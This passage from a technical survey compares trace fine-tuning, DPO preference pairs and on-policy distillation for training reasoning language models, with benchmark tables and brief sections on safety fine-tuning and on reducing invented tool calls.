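where each *D* measures how far apart two models' predictions for the next token are. The first term draws the student towards the copy that read the whole solution. The second, with a weight γ of only 0.1, pushes it away from the copy that saw just the numbers.

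The gains appear mainly when the model gets many attempts at each problem. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 hard competition problems, the model solved 46% of the problems at least once in 128 attempts, up from 41% before training. Without the second term, it solved 44%. Training with GRPO on the same 417 questions lowered this kind of score. A single attempt at such problems succeeds only about 5% of the time, so the improvement is useful mostly to someone who can check many answers.

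Mendes and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, which does write long traces, on 669 olympiad proofs by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Reinforcement learning with a verifier can't readily use such proofs. After training, the model needed a quarter to half as many tokens to match its earlier accuracy. The rewritten traces here stopped after 256 tokens, so the model learned from little more than the opening of each. Two weaker models gave mixed results, probably because they couldn't follow the proofs well enough to rewrite them.

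Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, use human solutions to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. They give Qwen3-4B-Instruct the first 80% of a solution as a hint, but not the rest, which usually contains the answer. The model then tries to solve the problem from the beginning in its own way. They take the problems it originally solved less than a quarter of the time and fine-tune it on its correct responses to them, both with and without hints.

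On 4,428 olympiad problems, the model solved 68.6% at least once in 64 attempts without hints and 70.8% with hints. It solved 5.9% of the problems only with a hint and 3.6% only without one. The table shows accuracy in percent after each kind of preparation, followed by the same reinforcement learning.

| Preparation | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 60.5 | 39.8 |
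| Own correct responses | 68.3 | 60.8 | 38.3 |
| Own responses and hinted ones | 70.0 | 61.6 | 40.3 |

Hints gave the best result on every test, but sometimes by as little as half a point. In a lower-compute setting with 16 rollouts per problem, the model without hints did better on AIME 2025. The comparison with raw human solutions is clearer, because models that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on those did substantially worse both before and after reinforcement learning.

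Cetin and colleagues go further and train the teacher, a 7B model, to read a problem and its solution and write the reasoning that connects them. The teacher's reward rises with the probability that a student model assigns to the solution after reading the explanation, but falls if the explanation contains steps to which the student assigns low probability given only the question. This penalty stops the teacher from just repeating the solution. A 32B student trained on 1,000 of these explanations scored 60.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 46.7% when trained on 1,000 tidied traces from a far larger teacher. With 17,000 examples, the scores were 66.7% and 63.3%, a difference of one question.

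In all of this work, a good trace has to be correct and also has to resemble something the student could have written.

### A thousand examples or a million

The strongest argument for curated traces is that a capable model needs few of them. The scores below date from early 2025, when most such projects started from Qwen2.5-32B, and today's models score far higher. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 817 carefully chosen solutions. Cetin and colleagues compared their own traces with Bespoke-Stratos, a set of tidied traces, and also list the scores for s1 and the untrained model.

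| Training data | Number of traces | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.7 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1's output | about 800,000 | 72.6 |

The first thousand traces roughly doubled the score, and the next 799,000 added about 20 points. These projects used different teachers and ran their own tests, and DeepSeek started from the base version of the model, so only large differences in score are meaningful. Ye and colleagues argue that a modern base model already learned the mathematics in pretraining, and that a few good examples teach it to use that knowledge. DeepSeek made much the same argument for R1-Zero.

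Selection matters most when the set is small. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on 1,000 problems picked at random from their pool gave only 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, barely more than the 1,000 they had carefully selected. Curation made up for using far less data, but it didn't beat training on the full pool.

DeepSeek's distilled models provide larger-scale evidence for this approach. DeepSeek fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the roughly 800,000 samples from R1's third training stage, without any reinforcement learning. The 32B version is in the last row of the table, and Fan and colleagues later measured it at 69.0%. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the 32B base model, it reached only 47.0%. The smaller *Ring-Zero* model showed the same pattern, but in both cases the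 teacher had been trained with reinforcement learning.

More data still helps smaller student models. Guha and colleagues built OpenThoughts3, a dataset of 1.2 million traces from QwQ-32B, and the 7B model they trained on it scored 53% on AIME 2025. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored 37.9% on the same test when Fan and colleagues evaluated it.

### Teaching length and safety

The student imitates everything about a trace, so it picks up the teacher's habits along with its answers. Shmidman and colleagues tested this with their 242,000 problems. DeepSeek-R1's responses averaged about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss's about 3,500, although both had solved every problem. The researchers trained two 12-billion-parameter base models on each teacher's responses. The table gives the percentage of problems each student solved at least once in eight attempts and the average length of its responses.

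| Student and test | Solved, gpt-oss traces | Solved, R1 traces | Tokens, gpt-oss traces | Tokens, R1 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo, AIME 2025 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12,951 | 29,328 |
| Mistral-Nemo, GSM8K | 96.4 | 97.2 | 609 | 3,883 |
| Mistral-Nemo, MATH500 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 3,456 | 14,293 |
| Nemotron-Nano, AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 7,980 | 20,179 |
| Nemotron-Nano, GSM8K | 97.0 | 97.7 | 375 | 2,010 |
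| Nemotron-Nano, MATH500 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 1,350 | 5,931 |

Accuracy was about the same, and the models fine-tuned on gpt-oss traces wrote about a quarter as much on average. The Nemotron model had already trained on R1 traces, so a developer can replace one reasoning style with another.

The comparison has limits. A score for at least one success in eight attempts can hide differences in reliability. After training on R1's traces, Mistral-Nemo's AIME responses were also close to the 32,768-token limit, so many were probably cut off. Both runs used the same number of training tokens, about 11.5 billion, but gpt-oss's traces are much shorter, so its students went through their data more than a dozen times, while R1's students went through theirs about three times.

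A developer can also teach a model to vary the length of its reasoning with the difficulty of the problem. Fan and colleagues did this with 1,000 problems from s1. They had the reasoning model write a trace for each problem, then gave an ordinary chat model more and more of that trace until it could answer correctly. If the chat model could answer without the trace, the training example contained a direct answer and no real reasoning. If it needed only the first few steps, the reasoning in the example stopped there, and if it needed the full trace, the example kept all of it.

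On five maths tests, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model then used 35% fewer tokens with about the same accuracy. Qwen3-4B-Thinking used 34% fewer, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 71.3% to 59.4%. But on code and science questions, the distilled models wrote longer responses than before.

This method suits safety training because developers can describe good behaviour in written rules more easily than they can verify it. Long reasoning alone doesn't make a model safe. Wang, Yu and colleagues conclude in their survey that reasoning models are often as vulnerable as other models, or more so.

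Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) describe OpenAI's approach in *Deliberative Alignment*. They took a reasoning model without safety training, put the relevant parts of OpenAI's written safety rules into its prompt, and had it reason about those rules before it answered, so no person wrote any of the traces. A judge model that could also read the rules scored the traces and answers, and they kept the best. They then removed the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned on the remaining prompts, traces and answers, so the fine-tuned model had to recall the right rule by itself and apply it in its trace.

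OpenAI trained o1 this way, and the model resisted jailbreak attempts better than the earlier GPT-4o while also refusing fewer harmless requests. Fine-tuning accounts for only part of the improvement, because it was followed by a round of reinforcement learning in which the judge scored the answers without access to the traces.

Two open datasets apply similar ideas to models that anyone can download. For *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek's distilled 70B model respond to harmful and harmless requests, then used a safety classifier to remove unsafe responses, leaving about 40,000 examples. Fine-tuning on them made two smaller distilled models safer with little effect on their maths and coding.

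*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes models on only 1,000 examples. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces after being given a written safety policy, and GPT-4o graded them on whether they followed the policy and reasoned about it correctly. The paper reports that safety scores improved by 40% on average, while reasoning scores fell by 1.1%. About a thousand examples were enough here too, perhaps because the models could already recognize harmful requests and only had to learn to check for them before answering.

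### Where imitation breaks down

A model that learns from a teacher's text is prone to accumulating errors. Once it makes a mistake that the teacher would never have made, it is in a situation that the training data didn't cover, and another mistake becomes more likely.

Suppose a student has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps, and one mistake spoils every step after it. It finishes without a mistake only 37% of the time, and on average about 37 steps are wrong. If it could recover immediately, the average would be one. More generally, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that total error grows with the square of the number of steps in the worst case, but only in proportion to the number of steps if the learner can recover.

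That is a worst-case bound, not a measurement of reasoning models. Traces from a reasoning model also contain mistakes and corrections, so the student learns something about recovering from errors. However, these are the teacher's mistakes, and a smaller student will make others.

Fine-tuning can also replace good reasoning patterns with worse ones. Fan and colleagues trained several models on the 1,000 traces of s1.1, a later version of s1 with traces from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, which already reasoned in R1's style, improved from 51.7% to 64.8% on AIME 2025. But Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 71.3% to 56.0%.

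The risk is greater when the training examples contain no traces, as in most datasets that companies use to adapt a model to their own field. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions whose answers came with a short explanation but no separate trace. They then counted how often each model still wrote a complete, non-empty trace before its answer.

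For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share on chemistry questions fell to zero while accuracy on those questions rose to between 50% and 57%, so a developer who looked only at the answers would have missed the problem. The damage also spread to maths. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace only 60% of the time, and its overall accuracy was 80%. It was right 98% of the time when it wrote a valid trace, which implies about 53% when it didn't. The model could still reason well but often skipped the reasoning, because every example it was trained on went straight to the answer.

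Developers can represent a missing trace as an empty block or leave the block out, and this small formatting choice changed the outcome. DeepSeek's distilled Llama model lost all its traces on chemistry when the training data left the block out, but kept 71% of them when the data included an empty one. For Qwen3-8B, leaving the block out was safer on maths. In both cases, the model's default format did more harm.

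Twist and colleagues got much better results by including an empty block and masking it, so that training no longer rewarded the model for leaving it empty. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B then kept most of their traces on maths and code, and many more on chemistry. Olmo-3-7B still often left its traces unfinished. Adding traces from GPT-5-mini to the training data worked very well for Qwen3-8B and the Llama model, but Olmo wrote a valid trace for only 22% of the GSM8K problems, fewer than with any other treatment. All these figures come from samples of 256 questions and two training runs per setting, so differences of a few points mean little, but a fall to zero or 22% is too large to be noise.

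## The case for training on preference pairs

Trace fine-tuning requires a response worth imitating, and reinforcement learning requires a reward and a steady supply of new rollouts. Training on preference pairs requires only two responses to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. The developer marks the better one as chosen and the other as rejected, then trains the model to favour the chosen one, which doesn't have to be good in itself. Many people could say which of two solutions to the train problem is clearer, even if they couldn't write an ideal one or decide whether a given solution deserves six or seven out of ten.

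The usual method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* to replace the older way of training chatbots, which used a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. They considered the older method complex and often unstable. DPO needs only a file of preference pairs, a frozen copy of the starting model, and a loss about as simple as the one for fine-tuning. Its supporters add that each pair includes an example of what to avoid, and that developers can reuse the file.

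### From a reward to a loss on pairs

DPO has the same goal as the older recipe, which is a high reward with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here *r* is the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, and β is the weight of the penalty, as in GRPO. For any reward, this problem has an exact solution:

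$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. With β at 0.1, a response whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's gains on it by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. *Z* rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, which makes it far too expensive to compute, so developers can't use the solution directly. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved it for the reward:

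$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

They then assumed the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that someone prefers one response to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so *Z* cancels out of the difference. The model that makes the recorded choices most probable is the one that minimises

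$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

where *y*<sub>w</sub> is the chosen response and *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected one. Each Δ is a log-ratio, which measures how far training has moved a response's log-probability from its value under the reference model. The separate reward model has disappeared, and the language model's own probabilities do its job.

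Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so for one pair of responses to the train question, with β at 0.1, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training raises the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected one's by 3, the difference between the log-ratios is 5, the scaled margin is 0.5, and the loss is 0.474. Each update pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down with a strength proportional to σ(−margin), which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.38. Pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

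The cancellation of *Z* also explains why the judge doesn't need calibrated scores. If a judge is strict about hard questions and lenient about easy ones, the difference in score between two responses to the same question doesn't change, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that the best model doesn't change either. But a single label doesn't record how much better the chosen response was, so a slightly better response and a much better one produce the same update.

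### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If they are −2 and −7 instead of +2 and −3, the difference is still 5 and the loss is still 0.474. But the chosen response now has only 14% of its original probability, and the rejected one has less than a thousandth. The lost probability has gone to responses that appear in no pair.

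Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and produced it with a single prompt and one-word responses. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it shifted to other spellings such as "yes", which is harmless.

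They trace the problem to similarity between the two responses. An update moves the model towards whatever distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, which largely cancels, and the remainder can favour an unrelated or opposite word. For longer responses, they measure similarity with a score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

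*H*<sup>+</sup> is the sum of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the chosen response, and *H*<sup>−</sup> is the same sum for the rejected response. The higher the score, the more training on the pair tends to lower the probability of the chosen response.

The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the drop. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports large drops in probability for both chosen and rejected responses, and describes pairs of similar responses as a natural result of how developers now generate preference data. Reasoning data seems especially prone to the effect, because two attempts at the same maths problem usually share most of their numbers and phrases.

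A common repair is to add the fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where |*y*<sub>w</sub>| is the length of the chosen response in tokens and α is 1. The added term falls only if the chosen response becomes more likely. They trained Llama-2-70B-Chat, an early chat model, on GSM8K. With plain DPO the chosen responses lost probability and the model scored 61.8%. With the extra term and the same pairs, they gained probability and the model scored 73.1%. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses first and then running plain DPO gave only 60.3%, so the term has to be present while the model learns from the pairs.

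The same experiments support the claim that negative examples are useful. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses alone, the rejected responses also became more likely, and ended up almost as likely as the chosen ones. The model had become better at writing this kind of solution, whether right or wrong. Training with the loss on pairs made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

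Very small models may benefit most from Pang and colleagues' loss. In *SAPO*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own correct solutions, after which it scored 37.8% on GSM8K. Plain DPO then cut the score to 8.3%, while Pang and colleagues' loss raised it to 41.6%. On two slightly larger models, plain DPO lowered the score by two to five points. *SAPO* uses ORPO, which also combines fine-tuning on the chosen response with a comparison of the chosen and rejected responses, but without a reference model.

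The extra term isn't always necessary. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found no benefit from it when they trained on fresh samples from the current model. They explained that their chosen responses had not lost much probability without it. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, removing similar pairs worked better than adding the term. Lanchantin and colleagues also point out that a lower DPO loss isn't guaranteed to mean a higher expected reward.

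### Choosing what the pairs teach

To train for correctness, the developer samples several responses, has a verifier check them, and pairs a correct one with an incorrect one. The eight attempts at the train question, two of them correct, give twelve possible pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues picked one pair at random for each question, and using every possible pair made no substantial difference. They skipped questions where all attempts were right or all were wrong. When all 30 attempts at a question failed, Pang and colleagues used the human-written solution from the dataset as the chosen response. That one solution can be paired with the failed attempts, which would be useless to GRPO on their own.

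To shorten traces, the developer can keep only correct responses and mark the shorter of two as chosen. The pair then differs in length but not in correctness. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a loss for this purpose that has no reference model and no β to tune:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

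Each *p* is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to a response's tokens. Without this averaging, a long response would have a low *p* just because it has more tokens. If *p* is 0.8 for the chosen response and 0.5 for the rejected one, their odds are 4 and 1, and the loss is 0.22.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Preference Optimization*, do the opposite and train models to prefer long traces to short ones. Their method, ThinkPO, is for models that developers have already fine-tuned on a teacher's traces and that no longer improve with further passes over the same data. The chosen responses are those traces, from DeepSeek-R1, and the rejected ones are short solutions from a small maths model, which take little compute to produce. The two responses reach the same answer in 8,080 pairs and different answers in another 2,000. The table gives accuracy in percent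 for two 7B models, one that Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned themselves and DeepSeek's distilled model.

| Test | Own model, before | Own model, after | DeepSeek's model, before | DeepSeek's model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| MATH500 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 87.4 | 91.2 |
| GSM8K | 93.9 | 93.0 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| GPQA | 35.4 | 36.9 | 47.0 | 49.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.5 | 46.9 | 58.6 | 58.6 |

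The 8.6% accuracy gain reported for ThinkPO in the paper's abstract is an average of relative gains, and more than three quarters of it comes from two additional AIME questions. The first model's average accuracy rose by about two points, from 55.3% to 57.4%, while its responses grew from about 9,100 tokens to 11,000. DeepSeek's model got four fewer AIME questions right, which may also be noise. The effect on length is clearer than the effect on accuracy, as one would expect when both responses in most pairs reach the same answer.

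For safety, the developer prefers a safe response to an unsafe one, but a response's trace and answer can differ in safety. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) found that some of their fine-tuned model's responses reasoned correctly about a harmful request and then complied with it, while others reasoned badly but still gave a safe answer. Together these made up about 15% of the failures. The researchers had a judge model rate the harmfulness of the trace, the answer and the whole response. They paired responses whose overall ratings were far enough apart, then computed the DPO loss separately for the trace and the answer, giving more weight to the part whose ratings differed more. If the traces differ by one point and the answers by three, the trace's loss gets a weight of 0.25 and the answer's 0.75.

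Hu and colleagues report that this weighting makes models more resistant to jailbreaks, though ordinary DPO already helps a good deal. On undisguised harmful requests, Llama-2-7B produced harmful content 14.1% of the time when fine-tuned on safety traces and 6.6% when trained with ordinary DPO.

Preference pairs can also teach a model to abstain. Suppose a user asks whether the 14:50 train is on time and the model has no access to a live timetable. In the chosen response, the model admits this, and in the rejected one it makes up a search result. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (2024) ranks a correct tool call above an "indecisive" action, such as giving up or asking the user for clarification, and ranks both above an invented or unsuitable call. Ranking correct calls highest matters because a model trained only to prefer abstaining to inventing might abstain when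 it could have helped.

That risk seems to be real. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests whether models refrain from using tools when they have none or only an irrelevant one. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which reviews these results, reinforcement learning on reasoning made models invent more tool calls, even when the training data was only school maths. DPO reduced the number of invented calls, but the models also became less useful.

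A pair can isolate a single fault if the two responses agree in everything else. *From Proof to Program* (2025) is about models that run code and then use its output in place of an argument. GPT-4.1 wrote a properly reasoned solution, then rewrote part of it to rely on the code's output, keeping all the intermediate and final results the same. Training on these pairs improved both reasoning and accuracy. According to Razin and colleagues' theory, such similar pairs are risky, so a developer who uses them should monitor the probability of the chosen response as well as the loss.

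### Preferences about single steps

A wrong solution often begins with several good steps, and rejecting all of it makes those steps less likely too. *SteadyThought* (2026) addresses this for models that abandon a promising idea too early. Both responses in a pair start from the same question and the same promising thought. The rejected response then moves on to other thoughts, and training teaches the model to stay with the promising one. The shared text has the same probability in both responses, so it cancels out of the DPO margin, and the update depends only on what comes after the split. In the train example, two traces could both begin with "3 hours 30 minutes", one continuing with "Wait" and the other with the wrong answer. DPO would then favour the correction without also rewarding the mistake before it, whereas GRPO and trace fine-tuning reward both.

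*Chain of Preference Optimization* (2024) builds a preference pair at every step. The model proposes several next thoughts, evaluates them, and searches the resulting tree for a path to an answer. Each thought on the selected path becomes a chosen response, and the alternatives at the same step become rejected ones.

*SAPO* compares whole traces but scores them by their steps. A verifier model rates every step, and the sharpest drop between consecutive ratings marks the likely first mistake. The reasoning model then tries to finish the solution from just before and just after that point to check whether the verifier found the right place. Traces with clearly higher average ratings become the chosen traces in the preference pairs.

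Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *SSPO*, get step scores from the model itself. After each step, they append a phrase such as "Thus, the answer is" and measure the probability the model gives the reference answer. In the train example, this probability should be low after the first sentence and rise after the correction. On medical questions that the model answered correctly at once but got wrong after reasoning, the probability tended to fluctuate or fall along the trace. The method, Self-traced Step-wise Preference Optimization, uses the scores to give each step its own advantage in reinforcement learning and, despite its name, doesn't train on pairs. It therefore needs fresh rollouts and a known answer for every question.

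### Fixed pairs and fresh ones

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for offline training, which uses a fixed set of pairs collected before training starts. The current model doesn't need to have written either response, so a developer can use public datasets or pairs left over from an earlier project. If another model wrote the responses, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the chosen ones first, so that the reference model is closer to the data.

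The weakness of preference pairs is that they stay fixed while the model changes. After some training, the model may no longer make the mistakes in the rejected responses, and its new mistakes appear in no pair, so iterative training collects new pairs after each round. Pang and colleagues ran four rounds on the same GSM8K problems, and accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. The improvement didn't come just from having more pairs, since twice as many in a single round gave only 74.8%. By the third round, they had to make the sampling more random in the hope of still getting enough wrong answers.

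Semi-online training refreshes the sampling model much more often, after every *s* updates. Lanchantin and colleagues compared values of *s* on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate runs for maths and general requests. A verifier sorted the responses in the maths runs, and a reward model picked the best and worst in the general ones. The scores are percentages, with GPT-4o as the judge for AlpacaEval.

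| Sampling model refreshed | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 |
| Every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 |
| Every update (online) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 |

Offline training achieved roughly half of the possible gain in maths and a quarter on general requests. Refreshing the sampling model every 100 updates was enough to close the gap in maths, where the results were also close to GRPO's. Between refreshes, the sampling model can generate responses to many prompts in parallel without waiting for the next update.

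Training on fresh pairs brought back some of the difficulties of reinforcement learning. It often diverged suddenly until Lanchantin and colleagues adjusted the optimiser. In the maths runs, responses could collapse to very short ones if the reference model stayed fixed, and the model's choice of words became much less varied. In the runs that used the reward model, responses grew longer because it scored longer responses higher. Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one model, an ordinary chat model whose solutions are far shorter than a reasoning model's traces.

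## The case for dense feedback on the model's own traces

Supporters of on-policy distillation argue that a developer can train a student model on its own rollouts, rather than on another model's text as in trace fine-tuning, and still give it more detailed feedback than the single score used in reinforcement learning, because a stronger model can score every token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) compares the methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing games and finding out only who won, not which move lost the game. Fine-tuning on a teacher model's traces is like watching a grandmaster make excellent moves in positions that a beginner never reaches. On-policy distillation is like playing your own games while an expert grades each move.

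### Scoring every token

The method has four steps.

1. The student writes rollouts, as in reinforcement learning, and the training program records the probability it gave to each token.
2. The teacher processes each rollout in a single pass, which yields the probability it would have given to each of the same tokens. It doesn't generate any text.
3. At every token, the program subtracts the teacher's log-probability from the student's. The average of this difference over the tokens the student might write is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models make identical predictions.
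4. The program uses the negative of the difference as that token's advantage and updates the student with an ordinary reinforcement learning loss.

In symbols, with π<sub>θ</sub> for the student and π<sub>T</sub> for the teacher,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big], \qquad A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

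Suppose the student starts the train problem with "3 hours 30 minutes". If the student gives the "3" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is log(0.05/0.6), or −2.5. The student then writes "Wait". If the student gives that a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the advantage is +1.6. The update makes the mistake less likely and the correction more likely, whereas GRPO would give both tokens the same advantage.

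Thinking Machines Lab gives a real example in which a small Qwen model answered a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The model treated it as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The heaviest penalties fell on the tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer got no penalty, because it was predictable from the preceding text.

The method needs no verifier or separate reward model, and it can train on short rollouts because a rollout doesn't have to finish. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a developer can implement the method by changing one line of an existing reinforcement learning program, so that the penalty for drifting from a reference model uses the teacher as the reference.

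Scoring also adds little time. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a training step took 868 seconds with one teacher of 4 billion parameters and 1,043 seconds in a variant that ran three frozen models, one of them twice that size. Generating rollouts, which reinforcement learning also requires, took up most of each step.

Thinking Machines Lab calls this reward "unhackable" because a low divergence always means the teacher would probably have written the same thing. The student can still learn the teacher's bad behaviour, so the method mainly requires a teacher that already behaves as the developer wants.

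### Qwen's comparison and a replication

The best-known evidence comes from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen's researchers first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on text from larger models, which they call off-policy distillation. They then trained the resulting model further in two separate ways. The scores are percentages.

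| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, solved at least once in 64 attempts | GPQA | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0 | 90.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| + Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| + On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation produced a better model than reinforcement learning did and took 1,800 GPU-hours, a tenth as many. But that figure covers only the last stage of the small model's training, not the reinforcement learning that Qwen had already used on its larger models.

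Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce the result. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with traces from OpenThoughts3, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. It then compared ways of reaching 70%. On-policy distillation took about 150 steps, or roughly 77,000 prompts with four rollouts each.

For further fine-tuning, Thinking Machines Lab relied on an estimate. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, the score had risen log-linearly, gaining about the same number of points each time the data grew by the same factor. Extending that line gives 70% at about 2 million prompts. That is ten more points for five times the data, and another ten would take 10 million prompts if the trend held. Thinking Machines Lab concedes that it might not, and treats its estimate as optimistic for fine-tuning. But it also mentions an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 86% after DeepSeek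 fine-tuned it on traces from a later version of R1. Imitation can evidently go well past 70% with a good enough teacher, though DeepSeek didn't say how many prompts it used.

The article's three figures for the saving, 9, 18 and 30 times, differ in what they include. In units of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs, the additional fine-tuning would take 15 to train the student and 34 for the teacher to write the traces. On-policy distillation took 0.82 for the student and 0.84 for the teacher's scoring.

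| Saving | Cost of further fine-tuning | Cost of on-policy distillation | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | Student only (15) | Student and teacher (1.66) | The traces already exist, or many projects share them |
| 18 times | Student only | Student, with scoring almost free | As above, but in GPU-hours, because scoring runs efficiently in parallel |
| 30 times | Student and teacher (49) | Student and teacher (1.66) | Nobody has collected traces for the task |

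All three start from the model already trained on 400,000 prompts. That first stage took 3.8 units for the student and 8.5 for the teacher. If a developer has to run it too, the 9-fold saving shrinks to about 3.4-fold, and the 30-fold saving to about 4.4-fold. These are still large savings, but on-policy distillation replaced only the later, more compute-intensive part of the fine-tuning.

Thinking Machines Lab used Qwen3-8B as the teacher, which worked slightly better than the Qwen3-32B assumed in the figures. Qwen3-8B is the finished model that Qwen had made from the same base, so the experiment recovered most of the ability of a model that already existed.

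In a second experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on maths problems, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. Distillation could also use shorter rollouts and smaller batches, so the lab estimates that it needed 50 to 100 times less compute overall. The lab argues that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, while distillation only has to copy the strategy once it has been found. Someone still has to run that search first, but any number of students can then learn from the same teacher.

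Sometimes the right teacher is an older version of the same model. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own company documents so that the model could answer questions about them. Training on the documents alone cut its score on IF-Eval, a test of instruction following, from 85% to 45%. Mixing in 30% ordinary chat data kept the score at 79%. The lab then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on chat prompts. IF-Eval recovered to 83%, and the score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%. This method needed no verifier, and chat behaviour would have been hard to score with one.

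### Teachers that don't help

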